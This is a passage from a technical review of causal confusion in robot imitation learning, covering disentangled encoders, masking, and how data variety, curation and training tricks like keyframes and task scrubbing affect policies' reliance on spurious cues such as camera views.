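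A simple case shows why. Suppose each image contains a ball at position b and a brake light of brightness l. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their joint density is

$$p(b, l) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(b^2 + l^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many (b, l) pairs is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

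$$u = \frac{b + l}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{b - l}{\sqrt{2}}$$

u and v are also independent standard normal variables. Two programs could therefore generate the same distribution of images in different ways. One draws b and l at random and renders the scene. The other draws u and v at random, calculates b and l from them, and renders the scene in the same way.

An encoder that outputs b and l is disentangled if the first program made the images and entangled if the second did. The reverse is true of an encoder that outputs u and v. Unsupervised training uses only the images, which are the same in both cases, so it provides no basis for choosing between the two codes.

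The round cloud is specific to normal distributions, but the theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. The proof converts each factor to its percentile, and then to the standard normal value at that percentile. It rotates the result so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones, then reverses the two conversions. The new coordinates have the same joint distribution as the original factors, although each depends on all of them. Infinitely many rotations would work, so infinitely many entangled codes fit the images equally well.

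Causal confusion makes this harder, because the factors in the demonstrations are not independent. Suppose the ball's position and the light's brightness have a correlation of 0.9. Then b and l are dependent, while u and v are still independent, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. A method that rewards independent coordinates would therefore score the mixed code above the true one. Training the encoder on random play, as de Haan's and Pfrommer's groups did, should help by weakening such correlations.

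### What masking does to a mixed code

If an encoder outputs u and v, no mask can hide the light without affecting the ball. Hiding v leaves only u, from which the best estimate of the ball's position is

$$\hat b = \frac{u}{\sqrt 2} = \frac{b + l}{2}$$

This estimate captures half of the variance in the ball's position. The remaining coordinate also retains half of the variance in the light's brightness. A policy that follows this estimate makes the same mistake as the earlier policy that aimed halfway between the cup and the mat.

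A smaller rotation does less damage. If the code is rotated by 10 degrees, the first coordinate is 0.985b + 0.174l. Keeping this coordinate and hiding the other preserves 97% of the ball's variance and only 3% of the light's. Masking can therefore help even when the encoder is imperfect.

But a small leak can matter more than its share of the variance suggests. Suppose the mask also keeps a third coordinate that tracks the ball exactly. The network can then subtract 0.985b from the leaky coordinate, divide by 0.174, and recover the light's brightness exactly. Noise in the code would limit this, but training favours any recovery that helps predict the expert's actions. Such a leak might explain the remaining gap in Pfrommer and colleagues' Reacher experiment.

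### What can rule out the wrong codes

The theorem applies to arbitrary data, but real images have structure that a method could exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentangling requires an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and that this preference must suit the data. They also suggest using weak labels, such as knowledge that two images share a factor, the order of frames in a video, or data from interacting with the scene.

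Interaction would help in the example. If someone switches the light on and off while the ball stays still, b remains constant but u and v both change. The same is true of a pair of images known to show the ball in the same place under different lights.

De Haan's and Pfrommer's groups rely mainly on an inductive bias to learn the code. The β-VAE tends to put factors in separate coordinates when they are worth encoding with different precision. This favours b and l as the coordinates if, for example, the light changes many more pixels than the ball does. If encoding b and l improves the reconstruction equally, little favours the correct code.

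Both groups also collect data from interventions, but use it to choose the mask after training the encoder. Pfrommer and colleagues measure the true state at the start of every expert run, and those measurements could have served as labels for the encoder. CIVIL does train its encoder with human-supplied labels, using markers to give the cup's position its own coordinates.

### How reliably the encoders work

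Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test how well inductive biases work in practice. They compared six methods, including the β-VAE, on seven sets of fairly simple images, such as geometric shapes and rendered cars. They knew the true factors, so they could score how well each model separated them.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in these scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and other chance elements of training. Runs with poor settings often scored higher than runs with good settings because their seeds were luckier.

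That would matter less if engineers could recognise a good run, but no quantity available without labels reliably identified one. Settings that scored well on one set of images beat a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time. Good reconstructions are not evidence of disentangling, because u and v reconstruct the scene exactly as well as b and l do. De Haan and colleagues chose the number of coordinates by reconstruction quality, which can show whether the code has lost the ball but not whether it has mixed the ball with something else.

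Stronger regularisation generally made the random samples that an encoder passes to its decoder less correlated across coordinates, as intended. But it made the encoder's means, which de Haan and colleagues' policies act on, more correlated. Correlated means don't necessarily mix the true factors, since those factors may be correlated too, but the result shows that the penalty doesn't directly control the policy's inputs.

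In imitation learning, an engineer can choose between encoders in a way that Locatello and colleagues excluded from their purely unsupervised study. With access to returns, the engineer could train several encoders, search for a mask with each, and keep the encoder and mask that perform best together. This requires more episodes, and it only works if at least one encoder has separated the relevant factors.

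### The rotated MountainCar test

De Haan and colleagues tested the need for disentangling by deliberately mixing factors that were already separate. They applied a fixed random rotation to the three inputs of MountainCar with the previous action added, so that each new coordinate combined all three, and then trained the masked policies and ran the search as before. These are the average rewards:

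| Search | Separate factors | Mixed factors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes of returns | −137 | −145 |
| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

MountainCar subtracts one point for every time step until the car leaves the valley, so mixing the factors added about 8 steps when the search used returns and 25 when it used expert queries. This is a good test of mixing alone, because a rotation loses no information and nothing else changed.

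The result supports disentangling, but the loss without it was modest when the search could use returns. With mixed coordinates, the search can still find a mask that weakens the previous action more than it weakens the true causes. The test also provides little evidence about images, because it has only three inputs and an encoder that fails on a real image may lose information as well as mix it.

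### The disentangling baseline on Atari

Park and colleagues included de Haan and colleagues' method among the baselines for OREO, their technique of hiding random objects. They did not allow any of the methods in their main comparison to interact with the game. These are the results across 27 Atari games, on the scale where a human player scores 100%:

| Method | Median, with digit | Mean, with digit | Median, clean screen | Mean, clean screen |
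|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 44.1% | 73.2% | 46.7% | 82.0% |
| Disentangling, no interaction | 36.2% | 71.7% | 36.8% | 85.4% |

The disentangling baseline beat plain cloning in only five games when the previous action was printed on the screen. But this comparison omits the search for the right mask, which is half of the method. Without that search, the policy has a code that may separate the printed digit from the ball, but no information about which coordinate to hide.

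The baseline therefore shows that an encoder and random masks are a poor substitute for plain cloning when interaction is impossible, but disentangling may still work when the search can use it.

Park and colleagues also ran a fairer test on six games, allowing the search 100 episodes of interaction. The search improved scores slightly, but OREO still did better in most of the games. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning disentangled representations from images. The representations may also have lost detail. In their reimplementation, policies that used a fixed β-VAE code predicted the expert's actions no better than chance until the team trained the encoder to predict actions as well as reconstruct images.

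That change may have introduced a new problem. The printed digit predicts the next action very well, so training an encoder to predict actions encourages it to preserve the digit but not to separate the digit from the true causes.

The Pong results also suggest that the code loses detail. The baseline scored −2.7 with the digit on the screen and −19.8 when the digit was absent from both training and testing, where −21 means losing every point. A code that fails to track the small ball could explain the lower score, but reliance on the digit can't, because that policy never saw the digit.

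### Masking without disentangling

Chen and colleagues searched for a mask without using a β-VAE. Their 2025 policy, Causal-ACT, gets its image features from ResNet-18, a standard network that is trained together with the policy and so doesn't have to reconstruct the image. They also argue that disentangling is unnecessary in theory.

Their Proposition 1 states that the causal model of an imitation policy is "uniquely solvable" for the action, meaning that a single function determines the action from its direct causes and random noise. The proof uses an earlier result that a variable has this property exactly when it has no arrow to itself. In the imitation graph, arrows into the present action come only from the present observation, so the condition holds even if the observation's coordinates influence one another.

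The proposition is correct, but it doesn't answer de Haan and colleagues' concern. Chen and colleagues define disentangling as independence between coordinates once the previous action is known. De Haan and colleagues worry that a single coordinate may contain both a cause and a nuisance variable. Suppose the expert's action equals the ball's position. In the mixed code, the rule becomes

$$a = b = \frac{u + v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

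The action has no arrow to itself, and a single function of u and v determines it, as the proposition requires. But u and v are now both causes of the action, so the correct mask keeps both, which leaves the light in the policy's input. Selecting coordinates therefore can't protect the policy from the light.

Causal-ACT's success at handing over cubes in simulation therefore needs another explanation, possibly that image networks already separate objects to some extent by location. The ResNet features form a grid of 15 by 20 cells with 512 numbers in each, and the irrelevant cubes always lay in the same places, so many of the features affected by a cube would have been in nearby cells.

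The search ran for only 50 episodes, far too few to estimate a separate weight for each of the 153,600 features. It may therefore have found a mask that happened to work well rather than the set of true causes. Such a mask is still useful to an engineer, but its performance is weak evidence that the policy learned the expert's causal structure.

### New distractions and misleading cues

The irrelevant cubes in that experiment never changed during the demonstrations, so, unlike the brake light, they couldn't be correlated with the expert's actions. The experiment therefore tests robustness to a visual change rather than resistance to a cue that predicts those actions. After the researchers removed the irrelevant cubes, the ordinary policy still touched the target cube in 87% of tests but lifted it in only 54%, apparently because its features had come to depend on a familiar background.

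These two abilities require different things from a method. A lamp that first appears at deployment makes the images unfamiliar, but the policy can't have learned to follow it during training. A brake light is familiar, and it predicted the expert's actions well throughout training. The rotated MountainCar test and the Atari games with the printed digit both involve misleading cues like the brake light.

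A method can remove random distractions without removing misleading cues. Park and colleagues tested DropBottleneck, which discards features that don't help to predict a chosen target. With the expert's action as the target, it should remove random distractions but keep a brake light, which is a strong predictor of the action. In Pong with the printed digit, it raised the score from 3.2 to 8.2, compared with 14.2 for OREO, and it made almost no difference in KungFuMaster. It beat OREO in CrazyClimber, so discarding useless features has some value. Park and colleagues conclude that DropBottleneck doesn't effectively cure causal confusion, because the causes and the misleading cues both help to predict the action.

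### A codebook for each coordinate

In *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, Batra and Sukhatme (2025) combined Diffusion Policy, a widely used imitation method, with their earlier encoder, ALDA (associative latent disentanglement). Their system learns the latent code and the policy together, which avoids one weakness of de Haan and colleagues' separately trained β-VAE.

The encoder first turns the image into a list of numbers. Each coordinate i has its own codebook, a short list of allowed values V_i1, V_i2 and so on. The system replaces the encoder's output z_i with a weighted average of these values:

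$$d_i = \sum_k p_{ik} V_{ik}, \qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i, V_i)\big)$$

The weights p are largest for the values most similar to z_i, so when β is large the result is close to the nearest allowed value. A decoder has to reconstruct the image from these values, and the policy receives them along with readings from the robot's joints. Restricting each coordinate to a few values of its own is an inductive bias that encourages the coordinates to separate. OREO, by contrast, uses one codebook for all parts of the image.

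The codebooks also correct unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the ball is at 1 and a new lamp raises the brightness to 4, while training values never exceeded 2. With separate coordinates, the system lowers the brightness to about 2 and leaves the ball at 1. With the mixed code, u is 3.5 and v is −2.1. Limiting each to the range from −2 to 2 gives (2, −2), so correcting the brightness also moves the ball from 1 to 0.

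Batra and Sukhatme tested their method in the ManiSkill3 simulator by changing the background, lighting and object colour, alone or in combination. Their method did much better at picking up a cube than plain Diffusion Policy and ACT, another common imitation method. It did about as well as plain Diffusion Policy at pushing a cube. In PushT, a harder pushing task, every method had a low success rate even without visual changes, but theirs did best under most of the changes.

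They then trained all three policies on 200 demonstrations of a real robot arm picking up a red cube. Each result comes from 20 trials:

| Condition | With ALDA | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Overhead lights on | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| Flashlight from the left | 70% | 0% | 55% |
| Flashlight from the middle or right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grey cube | 30% | 0% | 0% |
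| Extra objects | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large, even with so few trials. The robot experiment can't show how much of it came from disentangling, since the alternatives also lacked the reconstruction task and the codebooks. In simulation, a reinforcement-learning version of ALDA did much better than a policy trained alongside an ordinary autoencoder, so reconstruction alone probably doesn't explain the benefit.

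These tests all used visual changes that were new at deployment. The codebooks offer no obvious protection against a brake light, because "off" also appears in the training data. When a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, each coordinate is within its usual range and only the combination is rare. The system would pass both values to the policy almost unchanged, and the policy could still rely on the light.

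The encoder also depends heavily on its training data. In simulation, success fell almost to zero when Batra and Sukhatme changed the colour of the table. They suspect that the encoder had not separated the table's colour from the object's, because the two had never varied independently in training. Randomising the table's colour during training reduced the problem. Similarly, an encoder trained only on images where the cup and the mat appear together is unlikely to learn separate coordinates for them.

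### Separating the task from its appearance

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) use weak labels instead of relying on inductive bias alone. Their method, DILL, learns one representation of the task and another of the visual conditions, such as camera angle, background, lighting and image noise. It doesn't try to give each factor its own coordinate.

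The labels come from altering recorded clips. One type of pair shows the same clip under two visual conditions, and the task encoder has to give both versions similar outputs. The other shows two different clips under the same visual condition, and the other encoder has to match those. For a batch of B pairs, both encoders minimise the same kind of loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k^+)/\tau)}$$

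Here z_i and z_i⁺ are the outputs for the two halves of pair i, sim measures their similarity, and τ controls how sharply the loss penalises confusing one pair with another. The loss is low when each output is more similar to its partner than to the outputs for other clips in the batch.

Another loss pushes the two representations, taken together, towards a standard normal distribution, in which the coordinates are uncorrelated. This discourages the two encoders from storing the same information. The loss can't separate the task from its appearance by itself, because rotating a standard normal distribution leaves it unchanged. The pairs determine which information each encoder stores.

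DILL then trains a vision-language-action model with two additional branches. The "lookahead" branch predicts the task representation of the next few frames. The "current" branch summarises the present image, and training discourages this summary from overlapping with the representation of visual conditions. The model chooses its actions from the output of both branches. It doesn't need the two encoders at deployment.

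Kim and colleagues tested misleading cues directly in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot manipulation tasks. During training, the camera always filmed one group of five tasks from the left and another group from the right. They then swapped the views. A policy that had learned to recognise the task by the camera angle would ignore its instruction and perform a task from the wrong group.

| Version | Success, training views | Success, swapped views | Followed the view instead |
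|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| Plain policy, altered recordings added | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Lookahead with ordinary video features | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL without the current branch | 60% | 44% | 6% |
| DILL without lookahead training | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| Full DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

The third and fourth rows provide the clearest evidence that separation matters. Those two policies had the same architecture and training recordings, and differed only in the features they learned to predict. Changing from ordinary video features to DILL's task features raised success with swapped views from 0% to 44%. The version without lookahead training relied least on camera angle, so predicting the future was not what removed that reliance. Lookahead mainly improved the policy's performance from familiar views.

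The protection lowered success with the training views. Full DILL succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 82% for the plain policy with the same altered recordings. Kim and colleagues note that cues such as viewpoint can be useful as long as the correlation holds, so removing them may reduce performance in familiar conditions.

They also tested new visual changes with LIBERO-Plus, which alters the original tasks in controlled ways. None of the policies had trained on its altered images. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of an open robot model, was the strongest competitor:

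| Change | Plain policy, altered recordings added | OpenVLA-OFT | DILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 95.3% | 81.6% |
| Camera | 39.3% | 10.4% | 68.4% |
| Lighting | 56.8% | 76.8% | 69.4% |
| Background | 50.5% | 93.6% | 70.0% |
| Sensor noise | 6.3% | 49.9% | 68.7% |
| Average of the four changes | 38.2% | 57.7% | 69.1% |

DILL's advantage comes from tests with camera changes and sensor noise. OpenVLA-OFT did better with new lighting and backgrounds, and it led by 55.8% to 50.8% across all seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus. When the instructions were altered, DILL succeeded in 2.9% of tests, compared with 70.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. DILL's robustness is therefore limited to the visual factors it was designed for, and the four visual categories closely match the alterations that its encoders learned from.

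Experiments on a real robot arm gave similar results. In two tasks, the robot saw red targets only from the left and blue targets only from the right during training. When the views were swapped, the plain policy followed its instruction in 29.7% of trials and chose the target associated with the view in 47.2%. DILL followed its instruction in 80.2% and never chose the target associated with the view. In three other tasks, DILL also did better than the plain policy (82.0% to 64.0%) under moving backgrounds, cast shadows and clutter, although its encoders had not been trained on such changes.

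DILL's features probably still contained some information about visual conditions. Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the viewpoint, lighting or noise from the features each policy used to choose actions. The classifiers averaged 64.4% accuracy on the plain policy's features and 25.4% on DILL's, compared with 21.7% for guessing. As with the code that was off by 10 degrees, a policy can benefit greatly from incomplete separation.

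DILL avoids the impossibility theorem because people decide in advance which visual factors shouldn't matter, and software can then create pairs by altering those factors in existing recordings. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that misleading object layouts or starting positions would require other kinds of pairs. To stop a driving policy from relying on the brake light, an engineer would need pairs of clips that differ only in whether the light is on, and someone who knew enough to make those pairs could cover the light instead.

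## Whether more varied data removes the problem

An engineer can cover a brake light only after suspecting that it misleads the policy. Varied data might remove the need to identify such features. If the demonstrations show every task from every camera angle, the angle doesn't predict the task, and plain cloning gains no accuracy by using it. Experiments on current robot policies partly support this idea. Variety helps when it breaks the correlation that a policy would otherwise use, but a larger or more varied dataset can also leave that correlation intact or create a new one.

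### A million demonstrations in separate pieces

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings. Different laboratories recorded its sub-datasets independently, each with its own robots, rooms, cameras and tasks. Of about 182,000 tasks in the 27 sub-datasets examined, only 165 appear in more than one. Most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks.

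Xing and colleagues compared the images using features from pretrained vision networks. They found far less variety within each sub-dataset than in ordinary image collections, and the sub-datasets formed separate clusters with almost no overlap. A policy can therefore identify the laboratory from the background or camera angle, which often narrows the possible tasks to a few even without the instruction.

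Three policies trained on this collection seem to have learned to do this. In a simulator, the researchers told each one to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently went to pick up a can of coke, a task that appears only in another sub-dataset.

The same problem can occur within a single sub-dataset. In one from Berkeley, people moved around behind the robot while the tasks changed, so the background predicted the task.

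### How much the camera reveals about the task

Xing and colleagues use a simple model to calculate how strongly two sub-datasets link the camera view to the task. In the model, u is a factor that matters, such as which object to pick up, and v is a nuisance variable, such as the view. Each sub-dataset supplies half of the demonstrations. Within each one, u and v are independent, but the two sub-datasets share no values of u or v.

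The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits: one bit for two equally likely options, two bits for four. The mutual information I(u; v) is how many bits of uncertainty about u disappear once v is known. To compare datasets, they normalise it:

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u;v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

This is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

The view reveals which of two equally likely sub-datasets a demonstration came from, which is worth one bit. It reveals nothing more about the task, because u and v are independent within each sub-dataset. So I(u; v) = 1. Specifying u takes one bit for the sub-dataset plus the average uncertainty that remains within it, and the same is true of v:

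$$H(u) = 1 + \tfrac12\big(H(u_1)+H(u_2)\big), \qquad H(v) = 1 + \tfrac12\big(H(v_1)+H(v_2)\big)$$

If C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, then H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2, and

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

These are the results when each sub-dataset has equally many tasks and views, all equally common:

| C (bits) | Tasks and views in each sub-dataset | Normalised mutual information | What the view reveals |
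|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of each | 1 | Narrows 2 tasks to 1 |
| 4 | 2 of each | 0.5 | Narrows 4 tasks to 2 |
| 8 | 4 of each | 0.33 | Narrows 8 tasks to 4 |

The view provides exactly one bit of information in every row, so it still identifies the sub-dataset however varied the data within each sub-dataset is. But more variety does make the view less useful by itself. A policy can fit the demonstrations perfectly without the instruction when each sub-dataset contains one task. With four tasks in each, it needs the instruction to choose among them, though it could still use the view to rule out the other sub-dataset's four tasks.

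The sub-datasets have to overlap to remove the remaining correlation. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound for this case, which falls to zero when the sub-datasets share every task and view. The bound is wrong as stated because it doesn't account for how often each task and view occurs. Suppose both sub-datasets contain tasks A and B, filmed from the left and the right. In one, 90% of demonstrations show task A and 90% use the left view, independently of each other. In the other, both figures are 10%. The bound is zero, but in the combined data 82% of the demonstrations filmed from the left show task A, and the normalised mutual information between task and view is 0.32. The correlation disappears only if the tasks, or the views, are equally common in both sub-datasets.

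The model also can't predict whether a network will use the correlation. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks rely on the camera view more than the instruction because images differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do. In a linear model that starts with zero weights, doubling the distance between the two sub-datasets' values of a factor roughly doubles that factor's first gradient, so the linear model learns to use the factor faster. This fits Park and Levine's finding that rescaling a policy's inputs can change its success rate even though the inputs contain the same information.

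### Variety that helps and variety that hurts

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, the set of simulated manipulation tasks that Kim and colleagues also used for DILL. The robot had to put a bowl on a red plate, and the bowl's starting position varied by task. The training data had two sub-datasets, each with its own starting positions and its own range of camera angles. The researchers trained a diffusion policy without language input and a small vision-language-action model from scratch, and fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They then tested the policies with the two camera ranges swapped.

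When each sub-dataset covered only a narrow range of angles and the two ranges were far apart, the policies went to the wrong position and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this behaviour in all three policies, and eventually they began to succeed. Including more bowl positions in each sub-dataset also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not the diffusion policy, which received none.

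In another test, increasing variety made the result worse. The researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, and the small vision-language-action model's success on the swapped tests dropped to zero. The change had turned two sub-datasets into ten, each with a view that identified the task exactly.

They also fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm that had to move one of two bags. In the demonstrations, one camera filmed only the first bag and another camera filmed only the second, although both bags were always on the table. The researchers then swapped the cameras and scored how far the robot followed the view instead of the instruction, from 0 (never) to 1 (always):

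| Training data | Followed the view | Success with swapped views |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one view each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Third object added, filmed from both views | 0 | 75% |
| Images generated from the other view | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object is the most instructive case, because the new demonstrations never showed either bag from the other camera. If half of each camera's demonstrations show the third object, the normalised mutual information falls from 1 to 0.4, so the view still carries a lot of information about the task. But each view now appears with two different tasks, so π0 can't fit the demonstrations without the instruction. Once π0 had learned to use the instruction to choose between those tasks, it apparently used it to choose between the bags as well.

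For the last row, an image-generation model redrew every frame as the other camera would have seen it. This requires no new demonstrations, but somebody has to know that the viewpoint is the problem. Xing and colleagues also cut objects out of one scene and pasted them into another, which made policies less likely to choose an object by its surroundings. They haven't shown that either technique works on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment.

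Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, tested similar editing on ACT, the imitation method behind Causal-ACT. They pasted extra objects and containers into 100 clean demonstrations, then tested the policy in scenes with several lookalikes. Success rose from 39.5% to 100% when the container was always in the same place, but from 14% to only 64% when it was placed randomly.

The policy's internal state barely changed when the lookalikes appeared, so remaining sensitivity to them doesn't explain the weaker result. But that state also held little information about where the right container was. Another version, which also had guidance on where to attend and a cropped picture of its target, was slightly more sensitive to the lookalikes but succeeded 88.5% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that version had more information about its target. Still, a policy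 can evidently learn to ignore distractions without learning to locate its target.

### Fewer demonstrations, better policy

If the problem comes from the correlation, removing demonstrations should sometimes help as much as adding them. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a real robot arm that had to take a book from a shelf. The arm was supposed to pull the book out horizontally if nothing lay on top of it, and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations showed both movements equally often, but horizontal pulls more often had a white background and vertical pulls more often had a different one.

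All the tests used the white background. The policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and that book then fell. The policy succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44%).

CUPID estimates how much each demonstration contributed to such failures. Let J be the policy's expected return, ℓ(ξ) the cloning loss on demonstration ξ, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Giving ξ slightly more weight in training changes the return at the rate

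$$\Psi(\xi) = -\,\nabla J^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\xi)$$

The extra weight would move the policy's parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ), and ∇J indicates whether that move raises or lowers the return. The researchers estimated ∇J from 25 runs of the policy, counting each success as 1 and each failure as −1. They then removed the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrained the policy.

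The method mostly removed horizontal pulls in front of the white background, and success rose to 84%. It did this without the background being specified as a nuisance variable. Two methods that rated demonstrations by quality barely improved success, because the horizontal pulls were more consistent and so received higher ratings.

CUPID needs trial runs with known outcomes, much like de Haan and colleagues' search over masks. It also needs counterexamples in the data. The background usually matched the movement but not always, so removing some demonstrations could balance the rest. If all of the horizontal pulls and none of the vertical ones had a white background, no selection from those recordings could separate background from movement.

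### Too many histories to cover

An experimenter can film every combination of a few tasks and a few camera angles. Covering every combination becomes impossible when the policy also receives past images, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. *BPP* identifies this lack of coverage as the main reason that histories mislead robot policies.

Its experiments also show that predicting more actions at once can reduce the problem. Many current policies already predict a chunk of several future actions. In a simulated task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions changed between attempts, so it needed to remember how many it had pressed. The researchers trained a classifier to read this count from each policy's internal features. The classifier did well on the expert's recordings, whether the policy predicted 10 or 50 actions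 at a time. On the policy's own attempts, it did worse by a factor of 7.2 with 10-action chunks and 2.9 with 50-action chunks.

Long chunks also led to more correct button presses, even when the robot carried out only the first 10 of the 50 actions before predicting again. The benefit therefore came from training, not from acting for longer without looking. One plausible explanation is that repeating the last action is a much worse way to predict a long chunk than a short one, so the policy has more to gain from learning what the task requires. In the earlier brake-light example, the driver's command stays the same for 10 steps 82% of the time, but for 50 steps only 36% of the time.

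These policies still performed much worse than one that received the true number of presses as an input. Adding the regulariser described earlier, which trained the image encoder to predict that number, cut the share of buttons pressed in the right order from 55.5% to 19.0%. On the policy's own attempts, the encoder's predictions were only slightly better than guessing among the seven possibilities.

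This experiment is strong evidence that a better representation isn't always enough. The researchers knew the relevant factor, labelled it correctly and trained the encoder to extract it, which is more than a β-VAE can offer. The encoder did extract it from unseen expert recordings. But many other things in those recordings correlate with the number of presses, such as how long the robot has been moving, and the encoder could use any of them. Like the policy, the encoder is a learned function, so it can be confounded in the same way. However, the experiment doesn't show that a representation would fail if it kept tracking the right factor during the policy's own attempts.

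The remedy in *BPP* changes the representation. About once a second, a vision-language model classifies the camera images by a simple yes-or-no question, such as whether the robot has just picked up a mug. The policy receives only the current image and the past frames where the answer changed to yes, called keyframes. Suppose a robot has to add two spoonfuls of sugar to a cup of coffee and misses twice before the first spoonful goes in. The demonstrations may contain no such history, but the only keyframe is the one of sugar falling into the cup, just as if the robot had succeeded on its first try.

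On a real two-armed robot, the researchers compared keyframes with the full history and with Torne and colleagues' method, which also trains the policy to predict its past actions:

| Task | Current image only | History | History, predicting past actions | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find keys in drawers | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
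| Swap mugs | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle (share completed) | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

With the full history, the robot sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows when its gripper was empty, as if replaying a demonstration.

Keyframes increase coverage without any new recordings. Whether the demonstrations cover a situation depends on what the policy receives as input, so discarding irrelevant differences turns unfamiliar inputs into familiar ones. A correct mask does the same by hiding the red mat, so that a cup beside the mat looks just like a cup on it. The arguments for coverage and for representation therefore overlap. Keyframes and masks both depend on knowing what to discard, and for keyframes, a person supplies that knowledge by writing the question for each task.

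More data eventually worked in one case, the mug task. As the researchers increased the number of demonstrations from 200 towards 900, the policy with the full history got worse at first, possibly because the extra demonstrations included more ways of doing the task, but it finally matched the policy with keyframes. However, the mug task is an easy case because it uses only a few fixed mugs and plates, and the researchers didn't repeat the test on the longer tasks.

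### The same data can mislead one policy and not another

Policies trained on the same demonstrations can fail in different ways, so data alone doesn't decide whether the problem appears. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the LIBERO test with two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When the viewpoints were swapped, π0 went for the bowl position that matched the view in 99% of trials. SmolVLA, a much smaller vision-language-action model, never did. It succeeded in only 10% of trials, but its failures had another cause. Replacing the pretrained vision-language model inside SmolVLA was enough to bring the problem back.

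They then changed the training with a method called task scrubbing. A small classifier tries to identify the task from the image features alone, before these have mixed with the instruction. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + w\,L_{\text{task}}$$

where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets its weight. The classifier learns to reduce its error, but the sign of the gradient flips before it reaches the image encoder, so the encoder learns to increase that error. This resembles Wen and colleagues' adversary, with the task in place of the previous action. These are averages over three training runs:

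| Policy | Success, swapped views | Followed the view | Success, training views |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 62% |
| SmolVLA, scrubbed | 73% | 0% | 74% |
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 70% |
| π0, scrubbed | 48% | 0% | 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 100% | 66% |
| π0.5, scrubbed | 28% | 28% | 45% |

The method removed π0's reliance on the view with almost no downside. It was less reliable for π0.5, where one of the three runs still followed the view in about 90% of trials. In a real-robot test, Gerigk and colleagues tied each task to a cup colour and a background. A version of SmolVLA followed these cues in every swapped trial before scrubbing and in none afterwards, and its success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

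The demonstrations contained no swapped combinations, so the policy can't have learned from the data to prefer the instruction over the image. Task scrubbing builds in that preference, on the assumption that the policy should learn which task to do from the instruction and not from the image. This is reasonable for a robot that takes instructions, but it wouldn't help with a brake light, because the light and the pedestrian are both in the image.

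The features still contained information about the view after training, since a simple classifier could identify the task from the image features. Gerigk and colleagues think that the adversary kept changing how the features encoded the task, which made the instruction a steadier signal to learn from. Penalising the policy for attending to the image was a poor substitute for the adversary, as π0 still followed the view in 68% of trials with that penalty.

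The results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose w for each policy partly by its success on swapped combinations. An engineer who didn't know about the cue couldn't run that test. The experiments also involved only two tasks at a time.

When the cue and the cause are both visible, the policy needs guidance about which parts of the image matter. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, trained a small network on human annotations to mark the robot and the objects relevant to an instruction. During fine-tuning, an extra loss directs the policy's attention towards the marked regions, much as GABRIL does with human gaze. The policy doesn't need the marks at deployment. With unrelated objects scattered on the table, π0.5's success rate rose from 61% to 88% at stacking blocks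 and from 46% to 77% at threading. Those objects had not appeared in training, so the results measure robustness to distractions, not to misleading cues.

### A shortcut that more data leaves in place

In all these cases, the right additional demonstrations could in principle have broken the correlation. Guo and colleagues describe a case where additional demonstrations can't break it, because the misleading input is part of the quantity the network has to predict.

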